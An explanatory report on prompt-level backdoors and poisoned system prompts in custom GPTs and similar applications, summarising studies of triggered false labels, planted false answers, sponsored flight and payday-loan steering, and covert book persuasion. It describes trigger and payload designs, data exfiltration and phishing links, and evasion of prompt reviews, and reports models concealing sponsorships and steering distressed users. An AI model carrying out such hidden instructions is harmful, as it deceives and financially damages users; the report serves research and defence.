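# What hidden instructions in customized AI applications do to their users

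## Customized AI applications and the instructions users cannot see

A customized AI application is a general language model that someone has given a special role through written instructions. The model reads these instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message. Depending on the prompt, the same model can act as a tutor, a travel planner, a coding assistant or a filter for customer mail. Users normally cannot read the system prompt. The person or company that writes it, called the builder, has ordinary reasons to keep it private, such as stopping competitors from copying it, but this privacy also allows the builder to include an instruction that works against users.

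The best-known customized applications are custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced in November 2023. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's count of more than 3 million of them. Ma et al. (2025) described them as remarkably easy to make, since any subscriber could do it without programming skills, on the same type of account that users had. OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs. THE Journal's *OpenAI Getting Rid of Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (October 2026) reported that plugins would replace them, and OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date. Google plans a similar move from its Gems to "skills", no sooner than March 2027, according to Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*. Several of the main studies date from the custom GPT period,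 but the successors use the same combination of instructions, reference files and connections to outside services that those studies examined.

### The parts of an application and who sees them

The builder of a custom GPT writes a name, a description and a few example prompts, which users see, as OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* explains. The builder also writes instructions, which users do not see and which apply to every conversation. The builder can upload up to 20 knowledge files for the model to use as reference material, and can switch on built-in capabilities such as web search, image generation and a code runner. The builder can also define "actions", which connect the application to outside services. *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* (Antebi, Azulay and colleagues, 2024) notes that the builder decides which servers an action contacts and what content it sends. A model's request to run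 a service or program is known as a tool call.

| Part | User | Builder | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, description, example prompts | Sees them | Writes them | Displays them |
| Instructions (system prompt) | Does not see them | Writes and edits them | Holds the full text |
| Knowledge files | Sees answers that draw on them | Uploads them | Holds the files |
| Tools | Sometimes sees a request for approval | Chooses the services and defines the actions | Passes the requests on |
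| Conversation | Sees the displayed text | Sees only data that reaches the builder's own server | Holds the conversation |

The last row needs care because builders may still see some of what users type. OpenAI states that builders cannot view individual conversations. But it also states that when a GPT uses an outside service, relevant parts of the user's input may go to that service, and that OpenAI does not control what happens to the data there. The builder may run that service, and OpenAI's developer documentation for plugins lists observing incoming requests among the features of running one's own server.

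Plugins change what a user can inspect. A plugin can contain connected apps and skills, which are packages of instructions that sometimes include files and code. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* advises users to review a plugin's description, skills and apps before installing it, but does not specify whether they can read a skill's full text. According to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*, administrators of some business and education workspaces can open and download the skills that members create there. Plugins can also make a builder's instructions harder to notice. A person deliberately opens a custom GPT, whereas ChatGPT draws on an installed plugin whenever a request seems relevant, so the builder's instructions can enter a conversation the user began for another purpose.

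The platform is in the best position to find a hostile instruction because it holds the text. Antebi and colleagues gave ChatGPT the full configuration of each malicious GPT they had built and asked it to look for harm, and it identified the attack every time. The test was small and covered only their own GPTs, and Zhang and colleagues note that a real attacker would hide the instruction in longer, innocent-looking text. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, OpenAI scans a plugin's skills and tools and reviews the package before publication. A change to a skill's text requires a new upload, which is checked again. Changes to tools on the builder's server can go live after automated checks alone, and the code behind those tools stays on that server.

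### Backdoor, trigger and payload

Suppose a housing company uses a customized application to sort messages from tenants into "urgent" and "routine". The builder has added a hidden instruction to label every message about bicycle storage as routine. The application labels a report of a leaking pipe correctly, but it labels a report of a fire in the bicycle shed as routine.

The hidden instruction is a prompt-level backdoor, which makes an otherwise normal application misbehave when a condition is met, without any change to the model itself. The condition, here the topic of bicycle storage, is the trigger, and the false label is the payload. Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of trigger: a particular word, a particular sentence structure and a topic. The choice of trigger affects who can set off the backdoor. An odd word that nobody would write by accident has to come from someone who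 knows about it, so the attacker needs a way to get it into the input. Ordinary users can set off a topic trigger just by writing about the topic.

Some hidden instructions are always-on, meaning they have no trigger and apply to every conversation. *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) gives the example of an application that rates the mood of sentences from 0 to 1, with a hidden instruction that lowers every rating by a fixed amount.

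Guo and Cai also offer a formal definition that covers both cases. Let f(s, x) be the model's response to a user message x under the honest system prompt s, and let s′ be the altered prompt. The alteration counts as poisoning if there is a non-empty set X of messages such that f(s′, x) ≠ f(s, x) for every x in X. X can include practically every message when the instruction is always on, but a trigger limits it to messages that meet the condition. For the sorter, those are messages about bicycle storage that it would otherwise have marked urgent. Taken literally, the definition is too broad, because a builder who corrects a spelling rule also changes some responses. Only the accompanying description limits it to hostile changes, by saying that the attacker wants either worse results or harmful output.

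### How it differs from trained-in backdoors and prompt injection

The word "backdoor" comes from older machine learning research, in which the attacker poisons the training data or interferes with the training process, and the behaviour ends up in the model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Zhang and colleagues argue that this route takes a great deal of time and computing power for a large language model and ties the attacker to one task. A prompt-level backdoor requires only a few sentences, which the builder can quickly rewrite for another task. It also leaves the vendor's model untouched, so a safety test of the model alone cannot find it. It is easier to remove than a behaviour in the weights, though, because anyone who can edit the system prompt can delete the offending sentences.

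Prompt injection differs from a prompt-level backdoor in that the hostile text arrives with the material the model is working on, such as a web page or an uploaded document, and the builder may be honest. Injected text typically has to get the model to treat it as a command and set the system prompt aside. A prompt-level backdoor doesn't have to do this because it is already part of the system prompt. Guo and Cai report that their attacks worked without any jailbreak, meaning wording designed to get around a model's safety training. They also stress that a hostile system prompt persists and can affect every later user, while an injection compromises the response to the input that carries it, or to similar inputs.

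Guo and Cai describe how outsiders can also alter an honest builder's system prompt by exploiting a flaw in the application's software, compromising a code library it depends on, or intercepting its traffic with the model. The builder is then a victim too, but the result for the user is the same. Most of the research assumes the simpler case in which the builder writes the hostile instruction.

### Who the victim can be

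Antebi and colleagues consider a person who picks a custom GPT for its stated purpose, chats with it and acts on its answers. In early 2024, builders who wanted to stay anonymous could share a GPT only by link. Such a GPT looked much like one from OpenAI's store, and Antebi and colleagues warned that users could mistake one for the other.

Zhang and colleagues consider a different victim, a firm that builds someone else's customized application into its own product. In their threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker can do and wants), the attacker sells tailor-made instructions for a task and keeps the wording secret as intellectual property. The attacker controls only those instructions and wants the application to work well on everything except triggered inputs, so that the firm stays satisfied. They use custom GPTs as an example, but these do not quite fit because OpenAI does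 not let anyone embed a GPT in an outside website or product. It refers developers to its API, the interface through which other software calls the model. The realistic victim is therefore a firm that buys a customized service running on such an interface.

The housing company is a victim of this second type. Its tenants bear the consequences, but they never see the label on their messages, never talk to the application and may not know it exists.

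### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers describe a backdoor's performance with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears:

attack success rate = (triggered inputs on which the payload appears) ÷ (all triggered inputs)

Clean accuracy is how often the application is right when the trigger is absent:

clean accuracy = (untriggered inputs with the correct output) ÷ (all untriggered inputs)

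If the sorter receives 200 messages about bicycle storage and marks 190 of them routine, the attack success rate is 190/200, or 0.95. If it also receives 1,000 other messages and labels 920 correctly, clean accuracy is 0.92.

Clean accuracy and the attack success rate both mean little without a comparison. Zhang and colleagues compare clean accuracy with that of the same application under honest instructions. If an honest sorter scores 0.93, the firm has little chance of noticing the difference. The attack success rate needs a baseline because some outputs would match the payload anyway. Zhang and colleagues report the rate that random guessing would reach, which is 0.5 with two labels and about 0.07 with fourteen. Even this baseline can make an attack look more effective than it is, so the fairest comparison is with an honest version of the application on the same inputs. Suppose 150 of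 the 200 bicycle messages really are routine. An honest sorter that makes no mistakes would then "succeed" at a rate of 0.75, and all the damage would come from the other 50 messages, which are urgent.

Many studies of steering, in which an application nudges users toward a product or an opinion, use always-on instructions. They compare people or outputs under the hidden instruction with people or outputs without it. Because every conversation in the steered group carries the payload instruction, there are no untriggered inputs on which to calculate clean accuracy. These studies measure whether the model carries out the payload and how it affects the user, but not whether the model would hold the payload back until a condition is met. Evidence on that comes from trigger experiments such as those of Zhang and colleagues, which mostly concern short classification tasks. It is reasonable to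 expect that a model able to steer users and to wait for a trigger can do both together, but studies with always-on instructions do not show this.

### Three routes to the user

A payload can reach the user as words, as content the chat window renders, or as an action taken through a tool. How likely the user is to notice it depends heavily on the route.

The simplest way hidden instructions can affect users is through the words an application shows them. A false label, a slanted recommendation and a piece of insecure computer code all appear in full on the screen, but the user usually lacks a reason to doubt them or the knowledge to do so. One of the GPTs that Antebi and colleagues built gave working code with a security weakness, and a programmer who needed the assistant's help might not know enough to recognize it.

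Models format their answers in markdown, a simple notation that the chat window turns into headings, links and images, so users do not see exactly what the model wrote. A link's visible words are separate from its address, so a link with a trustworthy label can lead somewhere else. Antebi and colleagues built a technical-support GPT that used such a link to send users who needed help with a login to an imitation of the login page. To display an image, the user's software may have to fetch it from an address the model supplied, which means contacting an outside server even if the user clicks nothing.

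Tool calls can happen with little or nothing shown on the screen. The main safeguard is the approval dialog, which shows what a tool call will send and where, and asks for consent. OpenAI says ChatGPT "may ask" for approval, depending on the GPT's setup and the type of action. In a demonstration by Antebi and colleagues, a GPT posing as a psychological counsellor forwarded users' messages to an outside server, and a permission request did appear. They expected that people who trust the platform would seldom open the request to look at the data, but they did not test this on users.

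When a firm builds the application into a product, only one of these routes may remain. The housing company's software doesn't need a chat window or an approval dialog. It extracts the word "routine" from the model's output and files the message, perhaps without anyone reading the output.

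## Wrong classifications and false answers

The simplest effect of a hidden instruction is a wrong answer, which may be a label, a number or a statement of fact. Zhang and colleagues published the first study of this effect in 2024, and researchers still use their attacks for comparison.

### False labels on demand

Zhang and colleagues ran their backdoors on six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and three smaller open models, LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8×7B. The models sorted texts from five standard collections, and the payload was always a false label chosen in advance, called the target label. For the word triggers, the researchers inserted a meaningless word into each test text. For the sentence-structure triggers, they used software to rephrase the texts into a particular grammatical form. The topic triggers required no change to the texts. In those experiments, the model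 judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the hidden instruction set the same verdict for every text on one subject, such as negative for all sports news.

The table gives attack success rates for the word triggers. Where the researchers tried several target labels, it shows the lowest result.

| Task | Labels | Chance rate | GPT-4, lowest | Any model, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 2 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
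| Positive or negative sentences | 2 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.823 (Mistral) |
| News sections | 4 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.689 (Mistral) |
| Encyclopedia subjects | 14 | 0.071 | 0.999 | 0.568 (Mistral) |
| Product reviews | 6 | 0.167 | 0.966 | 0.293 (Mixtral) |

On text-message spam, all six models gave the false label every time, whether the target label was "spam" or "legitimate". The backdoor only slightly reduced GPT-4's accuracy on clean messages, from 0.973 without a backdoor to 0.958 when the target was "legitimate" (six more mistakes in 400 messages) and 0.940 when it was "spam".

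Hidden instructions noticeably reduced Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on ordinary inputs in the spam task, although Zhang and colleagues call the effect on such inputs negligible. Its accuracy on these inputs was 0.943 under honest instructions. With "spam" as the target label, it fell to 0.835 for the word trigger and 0.755 for the sentence-structure trigger. The model may have applied the hidden rule to messages that did not meet the condition. A firm that had seen how the honest version performed would probably notice a drop that large.

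Some triggered texts deserve the target label anyway, like the bicycle messages that really were routine. If an honest application makes no mistakes and the triggered texts are spread evenly over k labels, then:

share of triggered texts newly mislabelled = attack success rate − 1/k

A perfect score on the spam task therefore means that half of the triggered messages get a wrong label. On a task with fourteen labels, it means that about 93% do. Mixtral's score of 0.293 on product reviews means new errors in only about one in eight triggered reviews.

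### Where the attack was weak

The smaller models often failed to carry out the hidden instruction. With the sentence-structure trigger on the fourteen-label task, LLaMA2's success rate ranged from 0.381 to 0.590, while GPT-4's was at least 0.851. Zhang and colleagues suggest that LLaMA2 could not reliably follow the more complex instruction. They attribute Mixtral's poor result on product reviews to the length of the texts, which average 92 words.

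The gap widened when the researchers put the word-trigger instruction in a prompt of more than a thousand words. GPT-4 still produced the payload every time and Claude 3 Haiku almost every time, but LLaMA2 fell to 0.483 and Mistral to 0.390, both below the chance rate of 0.500. The researchers conclude that more powerful models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. A builder's customers would normally assume that a stronger model is safer.

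Even GPT-4 had trouble with one topic trigger, which required a text message to be legitimate rather than spam. Its success rate was only 0.585 or 0.690, depending on the target label. The models struggled to make that distinction within the task, so they could not reliably act on it. When the triggers were clearer subjects, such as the encyclopedia topics of plants or films, success rates ranged from 0.890 to 1.000 across all six models.

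Besides forcing wrong labels, Zhang and colleagues made applications refuse to translate or summarize triggered texts, and made them answer triggered maths problems with a number fixed in advance. Applications without the hidden instructions never gave these outputs, so the success rates need no correction for chance. In translation, the rates were 0.995 or higher on every model. On the maths problems, the rate was 0.940 for GPT-4 and 0.085 for Mixtral. The researchers then added a refusal backdoor to the published instructions of a real writing assistant from OpenAI's store, without releasing the result. The modified assistant refused 85% of triggered requests, and its other summaries scored almost the same as before.

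### Why routine accuracy checks miss it

Suppose the housing company from the earlier example receives 10,000 messages in a year, and only 20 of them concern bicycle storage. Its honest sorter labels 9,300 messages correctly, an accuracy of 93.0%. In the worst case, the backdoor turns all 20 bicycle messages from right to wrong:

largest possible fall in accuracy = 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2 percentage points

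Accuracy drops to 92.8%. If the company checks a random sample of 1,000 messages, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.8 points, four times as much as the attack does. If someone reads only 200 of the year's messages, there is about a two in three chance that none of them is a bicycle message.

The company would find the problem at once if it calculated accuracy separately for bicycle storage, but it has no reason to single out that topic. If the trigger were an artificial word, testing by topic would not help either, since the word might never appear until the attacker sends it. A side effect on ordinary messages is easier to detect than the errors the attacker wanted. A 1.5-point loss of accuracy, like GPT-4's on the spam task, would add about 150 errors a year to the attacker's 20. But the company would need a version without the hidden instruction for comparison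 to recognize those errors as a symptom, and a customer who buys a finished application rarely has one.

### What two defences achieved

Zhang and colleagues tried one defence for the platform and one for the user. For the platform, they had a model check a builder's instructions sentence by sentence for anything that would manipulate the output under certain conditions. They tested this on 198 real prompts from OpenAI's store, with and without an added backdoor triggered by a word. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both found every backdoor, but they also flagged 5.8% and 7.7% of the clean prompts, respectively. Across 3 million custom GPTs, even the lower rate would mean 174,000 false alarms. Ordinary instructions also contain many conditions, such as what to do if a customer asks for a refund, which may explain many of the errors. Judging each prompt as a whole worked much worse, with GPT-4 finding 84.8%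 of the backdoors and wrongly flagging about a quarter of the clean prompts.

Newer models seem better at catching such instructions. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which GPT-5.4 caught all of the 2024 instructions with no false alarms but missed some from a later attack. The paper also shows that attackers can write instructions that evade these reviews.

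The defence for users was a sentence placed before each input, telling the model to ignore the special instruction and concentrate on its task. It helped in most cases but did very little in others, such as word triggers on GPT-3.5, where the attack's success rate fell only from 0.998 to 0.985. Zhang and colleagues also report that the average success rate for topic triggers fell from 0.980 to 0.617, but the starting figure conflicts with their main results, in which no model exceeded 0.875 in that setting. The defence would also be difficult to use in practice, because the sentence referred to the hidden instruction by the heading the researchers had given it, and a real user would not know of any heading.

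A user can also screen the inputs with an existing tool that looks for out-of-place words. It found between 79% and 97% of the texts with a word trigger on four of the five tasks, but only 25% on the text-message task, where the language is already irregular. It found no more than 22% of the rephrased texts on any task. Texts with a topic trigger contain nothing odd for it to find.

### Altered prompts without a trigger

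Guo and Cai tested a broader set of tasks. They altered the system prompts of applications that detect spam, recognize emotions, look for vulnerabilities in code and solve logic problems, and made the answers worse. Their results are hard to compare with those of Zhang and colleagues because Guo and Cai graded outcomes by category instead of reporting success rates and clean accuracy.

Most of their instructions were also always on. A spam filter that passes all spam fails any accuracy check on its first day, but a distortion can go unnoticed if it is small and regular. In their example of an application that lowers every mood rating by a fixed amount, the order of the ratings stays nearly the same, so a manager who compares this week's customers with one another sees nothing strange. A company that phones every customer below a certain rating would still call the wrong people.

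One of their methods was to put worked examples with faulty reasoning into the system prompt, hoping the model would copy it. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, still solved the task correctly. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with ordinary models. When they replaced the hidden instruction with a few mislabelled examples, success rates fell to between 0.395 and 0.530 on a task where guessing would reach 0.500. Models evidently treat a stated rule differently from a bad example. They can weigh an example against their prior knowledge of the task, but a rule in the system prompt resembles a legitimate order from the builder.

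### Why a bare label is hard to question

The application gives no support for its labels. An employee of the housing company who sees "routine" next to a message knows that the label has two possible values, and neither would look unusual. The employee can check the label only by reading the message and sorting it again, which is the work the company bought the application to avoid.

When an answer includes reasons, a reader can check its claims against each other and against what they already know. Suppose the company also uses an application to calculate deposit refunds. A tenant paid 1,200 euros and owes 150 for cleaning and 80 for a repair, so the refund should be 970. If the application reports only "820 euros", the tenant may assume they had forgotten some charges. If it lists the steps, the tenant can see that it subtracted the cleaning charge twice.

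Reasons help less when the error comes early. If the application wrongly enters the cleaning charge as 250, every later step is correct and the refund comes to 870. The tenant would have to find the cleaning invoice to discover the mistake. Reasons also don't help people who never see them, and software that reads only the final label or total discards them.

### Wrong results from visible reasoning

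Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DarkMind*, tested whether a backdoor could corrupt answers of this more open kind. (The first author is not the Guo of Guo and Cai.) They draw the same contrast between a classifier, which shows users only its output, and a reasoning application, which also displays its steps, where inconsistencies stand out. Their trigger is something that appears in the model's own reasoning, such as a common arithmetic operation, so the user's question need not contain anything unusual. Some payloads altered the intermediate steps of the calculation, and others replaced a finished answer with a particular wrong one.

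They ran the attack on five models and eight sets of questions. The table shows success rates on four of the sets.

| Model | School arithmetic | Common sense, multiple choice | Common sense, true or false | Letter puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1.000 | 0.685 | 0.754 | 0.993 |
| GPT-4o | 0.945 | 0.672 | 0.686 | 0.951 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.950 | 0.665 | 0.708 | 0.944 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.745 | 0.167 | 0.354 | 0.154 |
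| Llama 3 | 0.720 | 0.134 | 0.474 | 0.193 |

These figures differ slightly in definition from the attack success rate described earlier. Guo and colleagues count only cases in which the model recognized the trigger and began to act on it, and they score that recognition separately. The share of all triggered questions that end in the payload can therefore be lower.

Arithmetic results are also harder to interpret because, for some payloads, any wrong answer counts as a success. o1 solved every school problem in the test under honest instructions, so the backdoor accounts for all of its errors. But Llama 3 got 78% of a harder set of maths problems wrong without any attack, so the 50% "success rate" of one of these payloads does not show whether the backdoor worked.

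The pattern across models matches the earlier results for labels. o1, the strongest reasoner of the five, followed the hidden instruction most reliably, and its accuracy on arithmetic questions without the trigger barely changed. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 mostly failed to follow the instruction outside arithmetic. Llama 3 also lost accuracy on ordinary questions, falling from 69.0% to 31.9% on the letter puzzles, so a user would have found the application useless long before triggering the hidden instruction.

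These experiments don't show whether people would catch the errors. Guo and colleagues judged how noticeable the altered reasoning was by using software to compare it with honest reasoning. But two texts can be almost identical and still differ in the one figure a careful reader would check.

### False answers to chosen questions

A hidden instruction can also target a single fact. In *SPECTRE*, Pham and Le (2025) altered system prompts so that a model answered a chosen question falsely, however the user phrased it, while still answering others. The attack targets people who download ready-made system prompts from public collections. Unlike users of a custom GPT, they can read the whole prompt, but the altered prompts look like ordinary instructions. GPT-5 and the other filters tested flagged fewer than 7% of them. Pham and Le first called the attack CAIN, and the conference version of their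 paper is *PARASITE* (2026).

The researchers picked general-knowledge questions that each model had answered correctly, then scored from 0 to 100 how closely its answers still matched the right ones.

| Model | Chosen questions, ordinary prompt | Chosen questions, altered prompt | Other questions, ordinary prompt | Other questions, altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 96.5 | 32.7 | 85.0 | 66.8 |
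| GPT-4o mini | 99.3 | 52.4 | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.6 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 61.0 |

GPT-4o mini comes closest to what an attacker would want, since its score fell by nearly half on the chosen questions and did not fall on the others. Llama 2 13B gave many more false answers, but it also lost 18 points on everything else, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of minimal damage to the model's general abilities. Pham and Le think this loss is inherent, because pushing a model toward a falsehood about one subject also disrupts its answers about related ones. They tested the two OpenAI models on only ten questions each, so those rows are rough indications.

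Making a model give a particular false answer is harder than making it answer incorrectly. Pham and Le tried this with questions about politics, history, health and common misconceptions. When the models answered in their own words, GPT-3.5 scored 84.0 for agreement with the planted falsehood and GPT-4o mini scored 52.5. With only two options to choose from, GPT-4o mini scored 45.0, which is below chance. GPT-4o mini, the newer model, was less susceptible here, contrary to the trend in the other studies.

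A related attack had larger effects. Fogel (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added hidden instructions to eighteen models by tampering with their formatting files. When a question triggered these instructions, the models' factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average.

A single false fact gives the user even less evidence of manipulation than a biased classifier does. The housing company could in principle audit its labels by topic. Someone who asks a history tutor one question about an election gets one fluent reply, and the hidden instruction doesn't affect the answers to any other questions they use to test the tutor. They can look the fact up elsewhere if they have a reason to. Pham and Le did not study how often people do so, and they tested only single questions, without the follow-up that might expose a contradiction. One of their examples, a question about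 whom to vote for, has no correct answer to look up, and a hidden instruction that slants the reply steers the user's opinion.

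## Steered recommendations and opinions

A recommendation can harm the user even if every statement in it is true, because the application selects which options to mention, how warmly to describe them and what to leave out. Many requests also have no single correct answer, so accuracy checks that could expose a biased classifier reveal little here. The builder profits only if the model follows the hidden instruction and the user follows the advice. Researchers have tested these two steps separately, mostly with purchases.

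### Whether models favour a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour airlines that had agreements with the site. This instruction applied throughout but was only a suggestion, so the model could still put the customer first. In the main test, the model had to recommend one of two otherwise comparable flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial so that a model's brand preferences could not distort the results.

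Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Qwen-3 Next in 70%, compared with 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Two other wordings of the instruction produced similar results. An honest assistant would have little reason to recommend the more expensive of two similar flights, so even 28% is high.

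The customers' messages contained hints about their occupation and circumstances, and most models took these into account. On average they recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of well-off customers and 48.6% of disadvantaged ones. To study this more closely, Wu and colleagues stated the customer's wealth and the site's commission outright and fitted a formula to the models' choices:

P(sponsored flight) = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ)

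Here cₛ is the price of the sponsored flight, cₙ the price of the cheaper one, w the customer's total wealth and r the commission as a share of the price. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight is α, while β and γ are the weights it gives to the customer's interest and the company's. Since the sponsored flight costs more, a positive β makes the model less likely to recommend it, but the effect is smaller for a richer customer. A price difference of $700 is 1.4 times the wealth of a customer with $500 and 0.35% of the wealth of one with $200,000.

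Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern when they repeated this test on GPT-3.5 in *Just Ask for a Table*. At a 1% commission, the share of sponsored recommendations rose from 15% for customers with $500 to 93% for those with $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% hardly changed these figures. But even when a customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models that Wu and colleagues tested recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average.

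In the classification experiments, stronger models generally carried out hidden instructions more reliably. The flight experiments showed no such general pattern, perhaps because a suggestion leaves more room for judgement. Larger Claude and Gemini models favoured the customer more than smaller ones did, but larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models favoured the sponsor more. Most models moved in the intended direction when the system prompt told them to serve only the customer, or only the company. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often in almost every case, sometimes more than 90% of the time, even when told to consider only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, with extended reasoning switched off, recommended it much less often whichever instruction it was given.

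### True statements with something missing

In another experiment, the customer asked to book with a specific airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative at least sometimes, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so almost every time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in any reply.

Omissions were much more common. Among replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, an average of 21% left out a price and 65% did not disclose the sponsorship, which customers might not discover even if they checked every fact in the reply. Claude 4.5 Opus treated customers relatively well and almost never described the sponsored flight as the better one, but at least 95% of its replies that mentioned the flight did not disclose the sponsorship.

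Maier and colleagues repeated these experiments on ten open models, which anyone can download, and on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which were also in the original study. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53.0%. When the models brought up a sponsored alternative unasked, they failed to clearly disclose the sponsorship about 70% of the time.

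The replication also shows how much such figures depend on the grading. Both teams used another model to classify the replies. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three graders, which counted sponsored recommendations in 47%, 65% and 71% of them. The results for concealment varied even more. Two graders counted an undisclosed sponsorship in about a third of all replies, and the other in only 5%. In an early version of the test, the grader also received the model's private reasoning. It counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure, although the customer would never have seen it, which lowered the measured concealment rate to 3%. Even by the strictest grader's count, the open models favoured the sponsor in nearly half of the trials, but the rate of concealment is much less certain.

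### Payday loans for people in distress

A payday loan, a short-term loan at very high cost, can harm a customer more than an overpriced flight because it can trap the borrower in a cycle of debt. Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote payday lenders, but only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. That condition should have protected users. Yet when a user in serious financial trouble wanted advice, nine of the models recommended the lenders in at least 60% of trials. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in no more than 1%.

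In the replication by Maier and colleagues, the ten open models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. These counts come from a keyword search that treated a reply as promotion if it named certain lenders or used a phrase such as "payday loan", even to warn against one. The researchers read 30 random replies and put the over-count below 2%, but 30 replies are too few for such a precise estimate. Even if none of the 30 were warnings, warnings could make up as much as a tenth of all the replies. Subtracting that many would still leave a promotion rate of more than 80%.

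### What a comparison table can do

Maier and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary customer could do anything about sponsored recommendations. In the flight experiment, they added one of four short requests to the customer's message and measured how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Request added to the message | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
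| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and do not discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| First list all flights in a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request worked best, and a customer can make it without suspecting a hidden instruction. It cut GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations to zero, whereas an order in the system prompt to serve only the customer cut them from 45% to 26%.

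The table may explain only part of the effect. The request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and on the open models a similar rule without a table worked almost as well. The experiment did not include a request for a table alone. A table does at least show customers the prices, so they can question a bad recommendation. But the price rule only helps customers who already know that price is what matters. Someone choosing a doctor or a school may be asking for advice because they do not know what to compare.

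This remedy does not solve the problem of payday loans. Maier and colleagues tested the added requests only on flights, and they argue that neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites would prevent the harm from the loans. A person in urgent financial trouble cannot shop around, and the damage is done once they act on the advice. A table might also compare only payday lenders and leave out better options, such as asking a landlord for more time. They conclude that the remaining protection is safety training, which teaches the model to refuse. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the loans in the original study, which suggests that a model can withhold such a recommendation even when its system prompt encourages it.

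The sponsorship instructions in the flight experiments were also mild. A hostile builder could instruct the application to leave out the cheaper flight, and a table of the remaining flights would look neutral and complete.

### Whether people follow the advice

In the replication, the sponsored flight cost about 1,350 dollars and the other about 600. A customer who always followed the open models' advice would overpay by roughly 350 dollars per booking on average (0.469 × 750). Real customers may ignore a recommendation or become suspicious of it, but an experiment with models alone cannot show how often.

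Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this on 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each participant explored a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and chose one to receive after the experiment. The software randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

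The shop had five versions. The first was an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. In the other four, participants talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two Chinese models. One chatbot showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally. The other three were told to persuade participants to choose the sponsored books. One of these came with a warning and visible "Sponsored" labels, and another was told to hide what it was doing. The instructions were active throughout.

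| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot, active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot, active persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
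| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The neutral chatbot is the best baseline for measuring the effect of a hidden instruction because it used the same interface. Active persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points over that baseline, redirecting roughly one participant in three. Concealed persuasion redirected about one in seven. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, so a builder would not need to pick a particularly persuasive one.

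The chatbots seldom invented facts. They praised the sponsored books and matched them to the reader's stated tastes, and they added caveats to other books or described them in a few flat words. These last two tactics were the most closely associated with participants choosing a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues did not control which tactics the models used, so some other feature of those conversations might explain the association. When told to hide their intent, the models treated the books more evenly. They described sponsored books in an average of 29 more words than other books, compared with 67 more when they persuaded openly. The more even treatment probably explains much of the difference in sales, and it gave participants fewer clues that they were being steered.

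### Who noticed, and what labels changed

The study measured detection accuracy by asking participants after shopping whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The score under active persuasion was only 17.9% because just 22.3% of participants reported any bias, although 80.1% of the books those participants named were sponsored. With concealed persuasion, 14.6% reported bias and 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored. Most participants never became suspicious, even when a questionnaire asked them directly, but those who did could usually tell what the chatbot was promoting.

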